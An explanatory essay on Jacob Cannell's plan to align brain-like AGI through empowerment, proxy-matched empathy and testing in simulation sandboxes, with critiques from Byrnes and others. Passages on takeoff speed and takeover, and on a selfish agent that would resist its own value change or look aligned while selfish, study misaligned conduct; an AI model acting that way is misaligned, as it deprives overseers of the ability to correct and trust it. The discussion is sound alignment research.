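# Jacob Cannell's case for aligning brain-like AGI by simulating human development

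## Cannell's argument in outline

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can learn and do about the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. The alignment problem is how to build AGI that works toward what people want, even once it is more capable than they are. Jacob Cannell, a software engineer who founded and runs Vast.ai, a company that rents out graphics processors for AI work, thinks AGI will resemble the human brain because the brain is already close to the best that physics permits. He proposes that engineers could therefore make AGI altruistic in roughly the way children become altruistic, and could check whether they had succeeded by raising candidate minds in simulated worlds whose inhabitants don't know they are simulated.

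Cannell has developed his argument in public since 2010, mostly on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and the risks of AI. In *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes* (2010) he proposed raising a community of AIs in a simulated world where they believe they are human, and expected them to be friendly because they would think like humans. Readers voted the post down, and he defended the scheme as an extra safeguard to use alongside others. In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (June 2015) he added a theory of the brain and a sequence of tests, running from low-tech virtual worlds through high-tech ones to reality, but he left the question of how an AI would acquire good values as "an interesting topic for another day." He turned to physics in *Brain Efficiency* (January 2022), and that September he combined these ideas in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022).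 LOVE stands for "Learning Other's Values or Empowerment," and a simbox is a simulation sandbox, a closed simulated world for raising and testing agents. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (October 2022) he simplified the goal, arguing that an AI need not learn people's values in detail if it works to increase their power to pursue whatever they value. In April 2023 he wrote two posts responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of the view that AGI will probably kill everyone. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023) Cannell disputed, among other things, Yudkowsky's belief that the brain is inefficient hardware running badly written software. Three days later, in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), he narrowed his criticism to "foom," the idea that an AI could go from the ability of one person to that of a whole civilization within days.

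Evidence of Cannell's views since then is indirect. In June 2025, staff at Vast.ai marked the tenth anniversary of his 2015 essay on the brain with *A Decade Later* (2025), and wrote that the progress of trainable, data-driven models had validated the idea that learning is the key to intelligent systems. This is the company's view of the 2015 essay, and it does not show whether Cannell still supports the 2022 plan for altruistic agents as he wrote it.

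### Alignment as a matter of degree

Cannell defines alignment in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* as the degree to which one agent steers the world as other agents would steer it if they could. He gives no formula, only a hint for the mathematically minded: weighted sums of dot products over discounted utility functions. A utility function assigns a number to each way the world might go, positive for what the agent wants and negative for what it wants to avoid. Discounting makes distant outcomes count for less. Write agent A's numbers as a list u_A, and those of another agent j as u_j. The dot product u_A · u_j multiplies the two lists outcome by outcome and adds up the results, so it is large when the two agents want the same things, near zero when their wants are unrelated, and negative when they clash. A's alignment with everyone else is then something like

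Σ_j w_j (u_A · u_j)

where the weight w_j sets how much agent j counts.

Under this definition, alignment is a relation between agents and comes in degrees. In principle, observers can estimate it by putting an agent in a situation where its interests differ from those of others and judging what it does. The definition doesn't specify how much weight to give each of the others, and most of the moral disagreement would be about those weights. For example, an AI could be well aligned with its owner but poorly aligned with everyone else.

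### Two pictures of the brain

Whether an upbringing could make an AI altruistic depends partly on how much of a mind is inborn. According to the evolved modularity view, which Cannell associates with the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, most of it is. On this view, the mind is "a crowded zoo of evolved, domain-specific programs," including separate ones for recognizing faces, foraging, and choosing a mate, and learning mostly adjusts programs that the genes already supply.

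In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, Cannell takes nearly the opposite view. A universal learning machine starts with a rough initial architecture, a reward system that marks some results as better than others, and a general learning algorithm. He also allows for a small library of simple innate circuits, comparable to a computer's operating system. Everything else starts as noise and takes shape through experience, and the machine applies its learning to its own workings as well as to the world. Cannell calls the adult mind "99.999% a cultural/memetic construct," but he gives no calculation for the figure, and it is best read as emphasis.

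Part of Cannell's case is that the genome can directly specify little of the human brain's wiring. In an animal with a thousand neurons or fewer, genes can specify every connection. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections, so genes can specify only large modules and the rules by which they grow. The rest of his case comes from experiments. In 2000 Sharma and colleagues rerouted the nerves from the eyes of ferrets into the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. The region developed the feature detectors typical of visual cortex, and the animals could use it to see, though less well than with normal wiring, which Cannell suspects was because the surgery was crude. In 2011 Thaler and colleagues scanned blind people who find their way by clicking and listening for echoes, and found that they processed the echoes largely in cortex that sighted people use for vision.

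A reader of the 2015 essay objected that the same brain regions do the same jobs in nearly everyone, that damage to one of them can produce a deficit as specific as face blindness, and that many mammals are capable of complex behavior from birth. Cannell replied that damaging hardware destroys whatever it has learned, so the deficits fit either theory. He added that small, short-lived animals have less time to learn and rely more on innate circuits; a rabbit depends on its cortex for movement much less than a large primate does. He called the rewiring evidence "decisive" against evolved modularity, "at least for the cortex." That qualification matters because the experiments that rerouted ferrets' nerves show that the cortex is flexible, but don't establish what the older parts of the brain contain from birth.

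Steven Byrnes (2022), in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, bases his middle position on that division. Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, considers the universal learning machine an excellent starting point for understanding the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala, striatum, thalamus and cerebellum. For the hypothalamus and brainstem, he starts from evolved modularity and looks for many small components, specified by the genome, that each do one useful thing. He thinks, for example, that people have an inborn face detector in the brainstem that responds just to three dark blobs in a rough triangle. Circuits of this kind compute most of the reward that trains the learning regions. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes the same division as a learning subsystem that can learn almost anything and a steering subsystem that determines what it has to learn.

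Byrnes and Cannell are closer in their views than the two schools they start from. By 2022 Cannell himself distinguished an innately wired "oldbrain" from a "newbrain" that learns during life. When Byrnes suggested that a full description of the human reward function would run to thousands of lines of pseudocode, Cannell answered that this "sounds reasonable." They disagree about how many separate inborn drives there are. Young children from different countries tend to prefer pictures of savanna with trees. Byrnes suspects that this reflects a crude innate preference, since an animal that had to learn by trial and error which habitats are deadly would often die in the process. Cannell thinks that curiosity explains such tastes without any special drive for landscape. He says the same of social status, which he believes infants learn to seek as they discover how much their parents' beliefs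 and moods control what happens to them. The number of drives matters to engineers because they would have to identify and reproduce each inborn reaction that human kindness depends on.

### The four premises

Cannell spreads his case over several long posts and does not number its steps. It comes to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Brains are near the practical limits of efficient computing.
2. Practical AGI will therefore be brain-like, and its upbringing will largely determine its mind.
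3. Evolution roughly aligned brains, by a mechanism that engineers can copy and improve.
4. Engineers can test designs safely in simulated worlds.

Conclusion: engineers can reach altruistic AGI by repeated trial in simulation.

If efficient intelligence looks like a brain, engineers pursuing efficiency will end up building something like one. The brain's efficiency also affects how quickly AI could improve after matching it. *Brain Efficiency* opens by supposing that the brain falls short of the practical limits by six orders of magnitude, a factor of a million. In that case, chips could keep improving for perhaps two decades after they matched the brain, and a self-improving AI might make that progress in a very short time, a so-called hard takeoff. If the brain is already near the limits, builders will have used up most of the available improvement by the time they match it. Cannell's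 plan relies on trial and error, so it needs the time a slower takeoff would allow. He still expects that time to be limited; Byrnes quotes him as putting the chance of AGI by 2032 at 75%.

Cannell needs more than brain-likeness to show that upbringing is decisive. In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, he writes that a learning system is shaped by its objective, its initial architecture and the data it learns from. He argues that highly intelligent systems converge on much the same objectives and architectures, so their makers mainly control the data, and therefore the world in which the mind grows up. Byrnes agrees that the learning algorithm of AGI will probably resemble the brain's, but he denies that the resulting minds must be alike. One brain-like algorithm with a thousand different reward functions could, he writes, produce a thousand wildly different sets of desires, and nothing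 stops a developer from rewarding an AI for making paperclips. Cannell's third premise gives Byrnes some support, because if a good upbringing were sufficient, there would be no need to copy an evolved mechanism that makes a child respond to it.

That mechanism has to curb an agent's drive for empowerment, meaning the capacity to influence its own future. Cannell considers this drive indispensable and expects any strongly intelligent agent to start with it, because the pursuit of knowledge, skill and resources sustains early learning. An animal that sought only empowerment would accumulate food and power but rarely use them for its offspring, so its genes would die out. Natural selection tempered the drive with lust, parental love and empathy. As the agent grows, it learns to model other minds, and inborn circuits help connect its predictions about their welfare to its own motives. Many people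 still turn out selfish or cruel, but Cannell does not count this against the approach, since a broken laptop is no evidence that computers cannot work, and engineers would copy the mechanism at its best.

The final premise extends a habit of deep learning, the method behind most recent AI, which trains large artificial neural networks on data. Researchers made progress in vision, speech and games by turning each task into a measurable test and competing to do well on it. Cannell wants to do the same for altruism, testing agents that do not know they are being scored. This part of the case can stand without the others, and a reviewer commenting under the essay called simboxes a valuable guide to testing AI even if the rest proves wrong. But tests can only sort designs that someone has thought of. The Bayesian Investor blog's *Blog post review* (2022), though sympathetic, has to ask readers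 to assume a design with a decent chance of being alignable before the testing scheme can help. The review finds Cannell less convincing on how to get such a design than on how to contain it.

### How good is good enough

By 2022 Cannell no longer relied on the idea from his first post, in 2010, that brain-like AIs would be friendly simply because they would think like people. He calls empowerment by itself "obviously unaligned and unsafe," and warns that an architecture that is harmless in a simbox could be completely unsafe if someone scaled it up and trained it on the internet. He suspects that a purely selfish mind is the simpler design and perhaps the more likely outcome. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* he argues that a selfish AGI and an altruistic one could be almost the same machine, differing mainly in whose empowerment they seek to increase. He concludes that alignment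 may be easier than many people expected, though not automatic. He also admits that nobody could tell the two machines apart from their words and deeds alone, since both would seek knowledge and resources.

Cannell aims to match the upper end of human alignment, "that of our most altruistic exemplars," and dismisses perfection as "a fool's errand." He hopes for superhuman alignment eventually, much as deep learning began by imitating the brain and later exceeded human ability at some tasks, but his plan does not depend on it.

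This is a lower bar than the one he accepted in 2010. When readers objected then that many humans are not friendly to other humans, he conceded that an AI would have to meet "a much higher standard than even idealized human morality." Another commenter pointed out that most people behave well toward those with nearly equal power, and that power corrupts. According to the Bayesian Investor review, whether an AGI as good as a very good person is good enough depends on whether a few such systems will come to dominate the world, and on whether they will cooperate with one another against human interests. Cannell's arguments against a hard takeoff give some reason to expect a balance of power, though the reviewer did not think them new enough to settle the old controversy. Cannell also proposes letting the most promising agents win overwhelming power inside their simulated world and watching what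 they do with it.

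## Is the brain near the limits of efficient computing, and must AGI resemble it?

A computer that erases information must release some energy as heat. In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer calculated that the minimum is kT ln 2 per bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature that is about 0.018 electronvolts (eV), where one electronvolt is the energy an electron gains when it moves through one volt. *Wiping data will cost you energy* (Johnston, 2012) reports the first measurement of this heat. Physicists held a tiny bead in a laser trap with two wells and tracked it as it flipped between them. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell starts from Landauer's minimum and argues that the brain, which he takes to run on about 10 watts, uses little more energy than any ordinary computer would need for the same work.

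### From the Landauer limit to a watt

Cannell points out that the bare minimum is enough only for a machine that is wrong half the time or takes forever. In a reliable machine, each bit needs enough energy that random heat will rarely flip it. For a bit with energy E, he gives the chance of an error as

α = e^(−E/kT)

Cannell puts the error rate at about one in a hundred at 0.1 eV, so he takes 1 eV as the energy needed for a reliable bit. He says the error rate at 1 eV is about one in 10²⁵, but his formula gives about one in 10¹⁷ at room temperature. Reaching one in 10²⁵ would take about 1.5 eV, though a factor of 1.5 makes little difference to an estimate this rough.

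He then treats a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, which is roughly the wavelength of a 1 eV electron. A signal pays the energy of one bit for every tile it crosses. Since 1 eV is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, the cost is about 10⁻¹⁹ joules per bit per nanometre. The brain has about a billion metres (10¹⁸ nanometres) of wiring, and Cannell assumes that it carries 10 bits per second on average:

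10 bits/s × 10¹⁸ nm × 10⁻¹⁹ J per bit per nm = 1 watt

The other large use of energy is at the synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. Cannell compares a synapse to a weight in an artificial neural network, because both multiply an incoming signal by a stored strength. The synapse does this in analog form, using the number of charged particles that cross, and random variation in that number limits the precision. With N particles the precision is about ½ log₂ N bits, so an 8-bit multiplication takes 2¹⁶ particles, which Cannell rounds up to 100,000. At 0.1 eV per particle, each multiplication uses about 10⁻¹⁵ joules. He estimates that the brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ multiplications per second, for a total of 0.1 to 1 watt.

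Wiring and synapses together therefore need one or two watts of the brain's ten, and Cannell concludes that the brain is within about an order of magnitude of the limit for its size. He was encouraged that the wires on real chips use about as much energy as he predicted, and that about 100,000 ions cross the receiving membrane in a typical synaptic transmission. But the result is sensitive to his choice of 8 bits, since each extra bit of precision multiplies the energy by four. He chose 8 partly because AI research had found that learning needs 5 to 8 bits per weight. The direct measurements he cites, from the hippocampus, came to about 5 bits, and at that precision a multiplication would use 1/64 as much energy. He expects synapses to vary widely in precision, with the most precise ones using most of the energy.

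### Why the brain is slow

Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, roughly a million times slower than a computer chip's clock. Cannell thinks this slowness makes good use of a limited energy supply. Power use rises in proportion to speed, so a brain-like machine that needs 10 watts at the brain's pace would need about 10 kilowatts at a thousand times that pace and 10 megawatts at a million times. Ten watts can support either about 10¹⁴ bytes of slow memory or about 10⁸ bytes of very fast memory. Cannell argues that the large memory is more useful to a learning machine, which has to store what it has experienced. He estimates that a person takes in about 10¹⁵ bits through the senses over a lifetime, roughly as much as the synapses can hold.

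Graphics processors (GPUs) keep their memory separate from the circuits that calculate. To run a brain-sized network, they would have to fetch every weight from about three centimetres away, which Cannell calculates would take 300 kilowatts at 100 cycles per second. The brain keeps each weight in the synapse that uses it. He estimated that a GPU of 2021 was fast enough to run a brain-sized network but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed. A thousand GPUs could hold the network, but they would run a thousand copies of one mind at human speed rather than a single mind a thousand times faster.

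### The dispute over the physics

Yudkowsky had estimated that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows at its temperature, because it pumps thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of nerve fibre. In the comments on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* (2023), he asked how a synapse that releases 10,000 molecules to pass on one spike could be near the limit. Cannell replied that a synapse reads a stored weight, multiplies by it and updates it, which takes far more energy than erasing a bit. Yudkowsky was not persuaded that this needed so many particles. Another reader raised a serious gap in the calculation that better physics would not close. The estimate covers the energy needed to imitate a synapse, but nobody knows how much of a synapse's activity thinking requires.

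DaemonicSigil, a pseudonymous LessWrong writer, disputed the limit. They argued that a suitable device could erase a bit and recover most of the energy that held it steady, rather than losing it all as heat. Moving a bit also requires no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any. A computer could also multiply digitally. Two 8-bit numbers contain 16 bits, and erasing them takes at most 0.32 eV, whereas Cannell's analog multiplication takes roughly 6,000 eV.

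Cannell replied that he meant conventional, irreversible computers, including brains and today's chips, which discard the energy of each bit as they compute. He accepts that reversible computers, which avoid erasing bits, could do much better in principle, but doubts that anyone will make them practical soon. When a commenter complained that he often wrote as though the limit applied to all computing, he agreed that this was fair and said he had sometimes left out the word "conventional."

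In *Time and Energy Costs to Erase a Bit* (2023), DaemonicSigil modelled a device that slowly lowers the barrier between two states and then raises the energy of the unwanted one, and found that it could erase a bit very reliably using an average energy close to Landauer's minimum. Cannell compared resetting a bit to standing a domino back up during a permanent earthquake, which is hard because a domino stable enough to stay up takes a lot of energy to lift. He also quoted Mike Frank, a leading researcher on reversible computing, who had written that any reliable irreversible device must use about 1 eV per operation. Frank then joined the discussion and explained that he had been describing conventional designs, and that more complicated ways of erasing a bit could get closer to the minimum but would usually take longer. He added that most analyses leave out the energy needed to run the controls.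 Frank's answer supports DaemonicSigil on what is possible in principle, but it gives engineers little reason to expect an easy way to get below Cannell's figure.

Cannell's model of wires fared worse. Another pseudonymous writer, spxtr, a physicist who works in nanoelectronics, calculated the losses in 100 metres of a commercial coaxial cable and got about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. Cannell's lower bound was about 10, roughly 200 times higher. Byrnes objected to modelling a wire as tiles, because when a chip changes the voltage on a short wire, the whole wire changes almost at once, so there is no series of separate bits for the signal to copy. In his account, chips waste energy because transistors need about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, while a signal on a wire would be readable at less than one millivolt. Losses grow with the square of the voltage, so engineers could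 in principle reduce them by about six orders of magnitude with a different kind of switch. Byrnes thinks several candidates are physically sound, though he is "not particularly holding my breath" for any of them to reach commercial chips.

Cannell replied that a coaxial cable is far too thick for a chip or a brain, and that he regretted calling his figure for wire energy "fundamental." He still thinks it significant that evolution and engineers, working with different materials, arrived at thin wires that use similar amounts of energy. Byrnes considers this mostly a coincidence, since his own model gives a similar figure for today's chips.

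Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had given a talk on Cannell's ideas, started the prize in April 2023 because he could not judge the physics himself. More than a hundred technical comments followed. In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023), he announced four winners, Byrnes, DaemonicSigil, spxtr and Ege Erdil, who received $150 each, partly from Cannell. The prize was for new and substantial technical arguments, so it did not settle who was right. But Gietelink Oldenziel wrote that he had become much more skeptical and that the tile model "seems likely invalid." He still found many of Cannell's points about trade-offs in brain and computer design sensible.

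Cannell's first premise is therefore much stronger as a claim about engineering than about physics. The brain may well be hard to beat with the switches and wires people can manufacture today, but the laws of physics allow far more efficient computers.

### Efficiency and the speed of a takeoff

Cannell considers the engineering claim sufficient for his argument against Yudkowsky. He compares his task to checking whether an upcoming nuclear test will ignite the atmosphere, which doesn't require proving that no future device ever could. In the comments on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, he set out what a sudden takeoff would require. If matching one human brain takes 10 GPUs and 10 kilowatts, and overpowering humanity takes the equivalent of 10 billion brains, the AI would need 100 billion GPUs and 100 terawatts. He puts the whole world's power production at less than 5 terawatts. A million-fold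 gain in efficiency would reduce the requirement to 100,000 GPUs and 100 megawatts, about the output of a small power station. Cannell thinks Yudkowsky's scenario depends on a gain of that size, and that the brain's efficiency makes one unlikely in the near future.

The weak point is the assumption that a dangerous AI needs the power of 10 billion brains. Byrnes observed in the prize discussion that Hitler and Stalin had one brain each. He thought even 5,000 brains' worth of chips a year would be enough for an AI takeover. Commenting on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, habryka similarly argued that an AI that cannot improve on the brain's efficiency can still build a brain the size of a factory.

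Energy is also cheap compared with human labour. Byrnes calculated that a machine as capable as a person could use 1,000 times as much power as a brain and still cost less in electricity than his local minimum wage. At 10,000 times the power of a 20-watt brain, it would draw 200 kilowatts, which costs $20 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is more than many workers earn, but much less than a company would pay for a first-rate engineer. Cannell largely agreed, saying that energy matters a great deal for robots, which have to carry their own supply, but that the supply of GPUs limited AI in data centers far more. In 2023 he estimated that a few hundred thousand high-end chips were produced each year, and Nvidia now makes far more than that. A chip shortage could slow a takeoff, but factories can expand production without making any single chip more efficient.

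Better software could also speed up a takeoff without new hardware. Cannell argues that the process that made the brain's hardware efficient also shaped its learning algorithms, so he expects limited room to improve on them. He admits that this part of his case is "softer and less quantitative." One critic noted that scientists differ enormously in what they achieve with brains of similar size and power, which suggests that the same hardware can support much better thinking. Cannell attributed these differences to small variations in brain hardware multiplied by very different experience. The critic also asked why a larger artificial brain would not gain new abilities, as humans did when their brains grew larger than those of chimpanzees. Cannell replied that the decisive change was language, which let each person learn from everyone else's experience, and that extra size alone would not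 bring another such change.

These arguments give some reason to doubt that an AI could go from human ability to overwhelming power within days on the hardware it started with. They have much less force against a takeoff that lasts a few years and includes building more chips. Cannell expects mostly smooth but transformative progress, leading to a singularity around 2048, and thinks the largest effect of digital minds will probably come from their speed. He puts the chance of doom at perhaps 5% to 10%. If AI ends humanity, he expects it to happen through AI gradually outcompeting people in the economy.

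### Whether efficient minds must be brain-like

Even if the brain is close to the limits of efficiency, a very different design might be just as good. Byrnes asks why an unfamiliar algorithm could not reach the same limits. He expects AGI to use brain-like learning algorithms, but for reasons unrelated to energy. Another reader pointed out that a computer needs an enormous table of answers to compute the sine of an angle in two steps, but almost no memory if it can take 200. Neurons are slow, so evolution could use only methods that finish in a few steps, while a fast chip might use quite different ones. Cannell answered that long sequences of steps lose their advantage once a designer counts the energy and time spent fetching data from memory. This supports his view that large minds must do many things in parallel, but it doesn't rule out the reader's suggestion of a large parallel network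 with a small, fast processor attached.

Cannell's best evidence for convergence comes from deep learning. Networks trained on natural images usually develop first-layer detectors that resemble those in the first visual area of the cortex, and he notes that trained networks are the best available models of several brain circuits. In the prize discussion, Byrnes cited a paper arguing that such matches are weaker evidence than they seem. Researchers typically look for a formula that predicts brain activity from the activity inside a network. Two systems that respond to the same features of a picture or sentence can pass that test even if they compute those features differently.

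The networks also learn much less efficiently than people do, at least from words. Cannell estimated that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on about 100 billion words, while an older person has encountered perhaps 10 billion. He calculated that such a model would need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words as a person to reach roughly human performance. He attributed part of the gap to people connecting words to what they see and do, and took the rest as a sign that AI developers still have things to learn from the brain.

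In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell gives a separate reason to expect human-like AI. Engineers can make one network imitate another by training it on the other's inputs and outputs, a technique called distillation. People's writing is an output of their minds, so a model trained on the internet is partly a distillation of human thought. Cannell says this is why language models respond to flattery and, in 2023, were bad at multiplying large numbers. Critics replied that a model can learn to predict human mistakes without thinking as humans do, and that some odd strings of text made models behave in ways no person would. Models have also largely overcome their weakness at multiplication, now that they can write out their working or use a calculator. Any likeness produced by distillation comes from the training data, so it doesn't support the claim that physics forces AGI to resemble a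 brain. It may also fade as developers rely more on other kinds of training.

### Cannell's forecasts

Cannell's main forecasts were that AGI would most likely arrive in the 2020s, with a 75% chance by 2032. As of December 2026, neither deadline has passed, though the progress of the past four years has made the forecasts look less bold. He also predicted in 2023 that AGI would need about as much training compute as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Developers have since trained models with considerably more, but the prediction is hard to score because he didn't say that any model trained with that much compute would be AGI.

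Cannell thought that AGI would require recurrence, and that transformers in their current form were unlikely to reach it. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which pass each piece of text through a fixed number of layers. A recurrent network feeds its internal state back into itself, so it can keep working on a problem for as many steps as the problem requires.

Since 2024, developers have trained transformers to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The text a model writes becomes part of its next input, so it can continue a calculation for many more steps than its layers would otherwise allow. Models became much better at hard problems once they could loop in this way, which partly supports Cannell's view. But the loop runs through written text, and developers obtained it mainly by changing how they train and use transformers, without needing a recurrent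 design. If models of this kind reach AGI, Cannell will have been right that a mind has to work in repeated steps, but he will have overestimated how much of the architecture had to change.

The written loop is also narrower than the brain's. Later steps can use the model's earlier internal activity, but a result from the top layer can return to the bottom layer only as text, a restriction the brain doesn't have. If designs that feed their full internal state back work much better, that would support Cannell's original forecast more directly than today's reasoning models do.

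## How an artificial mind would learn to care about others

Cannell's third premise is that evolution found a way to make brains care about one another and that engineers can copy it. In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, he turns this into a four-stage design. An agent first learns by seeking power over its own future. As it learns, it builds models of the agents around it. Simple built-in circuits then help connect those models to its utility function. By the end of its upbringing, the agent pursues what others want, or their power to get it, instead of its own power.

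Cannell doesn't expect the second stage to be difficult. An agent that lives among others has to predict what they will do, and it can't do that well without some model of what they want. Charlie Steiner, who writes about alignment on LessWrong, doubted that an AI would model people as they see themselves, though he later partly changed his mind. An AI that didn't model them this way could predict perfectly when a smoker will have her next cigarette and still miss that she wants to quit.

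Cannell thinks the harder problem is getting the agent to care about others. A group of neurons among the agent's billions of artificial neurons will come to represent what another agent wants. Nobody can know in advance where or when that group will form, so engineers cannot wire it to the utility function at the start.

### Learning by seeking power

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed empowerment in 2005 as a goal that would suit almost any agent. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* defines it as the information capacity of an agent's "actuation channel," the route by which its actions affect the world. For an agent in state s, this is

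E(s) = max I(A; S′)

where A is a sequence of actions, S′ is the state of the world afterwards, and I is their mutual information, the number of bits that the actions reveal about the later state. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose among its possible actions. Mutual information can also be written as

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

where H measures uncertainty in bits. In a perfectly predictable world, the actions settle what happens, so the second term is zero. The first term is largest when the agent is equally likely to end up in each state it can reach. With N reachable states, empowerment is therefore log₂ N.

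A prisoner who can either stay in a cell or step into a yard has two reachable states, or 1 bit of empowerment. Someone standing in a hall with doors to eight rooms has 3 bits. If every door opened onto a random room, that person would have zero bits, because their choice of door would not affect where they ended up. A dead agent has only one future, so its empowerment is log₂ 1, which is zero. An agent that maximizes empowerment will therefore try to stay alive without being told to.

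Cannell wants agents to start with this goal because it helps with almost any other. In the game Minecraft, cutting wood is a good first step whether a player wants to build a castle or explore caves. A wooden pickaxe can mine stone, a stone pickaxe can mine iron, and an iron pickaxe can mine the diamonds for better tools. An agent that valued its options would have reason to follow the same steps even with no project in mind. Cannell thinks brains evolved to work this way because reproduction is too distant to guide an infant's learning.

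In simple simulated worlds, agents maximizing approximations of empowerment have learned to use keys, escape predators and open doors. But a new agent can't yet predict what its actions will do, so it can't recognize a powerful position. Cannell therefore expects it to begin with curiosity, seeking out surprises until it understands the world well enough to control it.

Byrnes doubts that infants pursue empowerment, since they could not realistically work out which actions lead to it. He argues in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* that evolution supplied separate drives, such as a fear of heights, that tend to increase empowerment without aiming at it. Cannell replies that babies don't know how to control their limbs at first, and learn to do so through a general drive for control. An engineer could use such a drive even if Byrnes is right about babies, but the human example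 would then be weaker evidence that the drive leads to a mind like ours.

A learner also needs plasticity, the capacity to be changed by the world. In a talk summarized in Sensorimotor AI's *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)* (2026), the AI researcher David Abel defined plasticity with the same mathematics as empowerment and proved that no agent can maximize both at once. Cannell's first stage doesn't require maximizing either, but its designers would have to balance the two, and the best balance may shift as the agent grows up.

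### From a crude detector to a learned concept

A newly hatched gosling follows the first large moving thing it sees. This is usually its mother, but the gosling may follow a person if it sees one first. Cannell sees this imprinting as one case of a general method by which evolution attached inborn behavior to concepts an animal has to learn. He calls the method correlation-guided proxy matching.

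His clearest example is the human face. Newborns have a crude inborn detector that responds to patterns about as simple as a smiley face. The cortex starts with no concept of a face and gradually learns one from experience. When a face appears, the detector and the developing cortical circuit tend to fire together, which lets older brain regions find that circuit and connect to it. The detector only has to be good enough to distinguish that circuit from the others. Once the connection exists, any inborn response to faces benefits from what the cortex later learns about them.

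The match has to happen during a limited period, and it depends on the young animal seeing roughly what its ancestors saw. The gosling that follows a person has matched to the wrong thing. An artificial agent raised in a badly designed world could make the same mistake and attach its concern to something that merely resembled another agent's welfare.

Cannell thinks empathy develops through the same process. People show their feelings through facial expressions, tone of voice and pupil size, and inborn circuits in others detect these signals. These circuits help locate the brain's learned model of what other people feel. Since the brain uses that model when it plans, a person can be moved by the distress an action *would* cause, before anyone shows it. Cannell adds that the brain may also use its own emotional circuits as a template for other people's.

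Engineers could try to copy all these inborn detectors, but Cannell considers that rather complex and prefers a shortcut that was unavailable to evolution. They would raise early agents in a simulated world, search their networks for the circuit that represents what others want, and trim it down. They would then build that circuit into the next generation as its crude detector. The first agents don't have to be altruistic for this to work, because a selfish agent also has to predict what others want.

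The shortcut works only if researchers can recognize the circuit when they find it. Byrnes calls this "a perfectly good idea" but sees no strong reason to be confident that it will work. Cannell also hopes to follow an agent's reasoning by listening to its inner monologue. Byrnes points out that his own monologue is full of made-up terms that mean something only to him, and that he uses the same words for very different thoughts.

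### The handover

After the models are connected to the utility function, the agent still has the selfish drive it started with. Cannell wants concern for others to replace that drive gradually, and he calls balancing the two the central difficulty in aligning brain-like AGI. If the change comes too early, the agent may stop learning well, or may try to help others before it understands them. If it comes too late, the agent may become powerful while it is still selfish.

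Cannell gives no rule for when to make the change and expects to find the right moment by testing many designs. Age alone would be a poor guide, since agents could learn at very different speeds. Waiting is also risky, because a selfish agent that understood its own design would have a reason to prevent the change, as pursuing new goals would poorly serve its present ones. Cannell's test agents wouldn't know enough about computers to see the change coming, but an AI trained on human writing might.

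Cannell suggests that the finished agent should give more weight to the wants of agents that are themselves altruistic, so that selfish ones cannot take advantage of it. This is a sensible defence against exploitation, but it requires the agent to judge how altruistic others are, and anyone it wrongly judged selfish would get less help.

### Would it have human values?

Byrnes objects most directly to this premise when he argues that the same learning algorithm could produce very different desires under different reward functions. He adds that such minds might all behave alike for a while, because each would find power useful. Cannell expects AGI to be human-like partly because it will grow up with human language and culture. But an AI could learn a great deal about kindness from a human upbringing and remain as selfish as before. Cannell nearly concedes this when he says that learning what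 people value is the easy part and that the agent must be made to care.

Byrnes and Cannell also disagree about the number of inborn social drives. Byrnes guesses that people have around 30 inborn social reactions and that Cannell may be expecting about five. He thinks existing neuroscience is mostly no help with the questions an engineer would ask, and describes himself as "poring over technical studies of neuropeptide receptors." Cannell replied that he doesn't expect to find the answer ready-made in the literature either. He considers working out these mechanisms and testing them in simulated worlds a large part of the research project.

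In 2024, Byrnes proposed his own mechanism, in which crude detectors for signs of other people, such as faces and voices, train a learned signal that switches on whenever someone is thinking about another person. Other inborn circuits can then treat a feeling differently when that signal accompanies it. For example, imagining someone's pain can produce compassion if the person is a friend and pleasure if the person is an enemy. This is still a hypothesis about the brain, but if it is right, proxy matching solves only part of the problem, because it finds the concept of another person while further circuits determine whether the response is kind or cruel.

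Even sympathy doesn't always lead to help. In a 2022 comment on Cannell's empowerment essay, Byrnes noted that someone distressed by another person's helplessness can feel better by helping, by avoiding thinking about the person, or by no longer regarding the person as someone who matters. People do all three, so engineers would have to make an artificial mind reliably respond by helping.

### The trouble with keeping options open

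Cannell proposes an AI that increases people's empowerment. Byrnes's main objection is that people want power in order to use it. Someone who spends $100 on a good meal has fewer options afterwards, so an AI that cared only about their future options would prefer that they keep the money, and that they not want to spend it in the first place. Byrnes fears that such an AI would make people more capable but remove their desire for anything except power.

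Friendship is one of his examples. If some future system of automated contracts managed cooperation better than trust between friends does, an AI might increase people's empowerment by installing the system and deleting the feelings that friendship depends on. Steiner made a similar point by comparing people's values to rivers that all run into the same ocean. A human and a machine devoted to making paperclips would both end up wanting only power, and would lose the goals they had wanted it for.

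Cannell gave three replies. First, the AI could maximize people's empowerment at a fixed date, such as 2048, and be indifferent to how they used it in 2049. Byrnes accepted that this would avoid the specific problem he had raised. Second, the AI could learn a separate model of what people want in the short term, including fun and friendship, and use empowerment only for the long term. Third, it could use a conservative definition of humanity that rules out changing people too much. Cannell argues that any successful plan needs such a limit, because otherwise an AI could satisfy "our" values by turning us into copies of itself.

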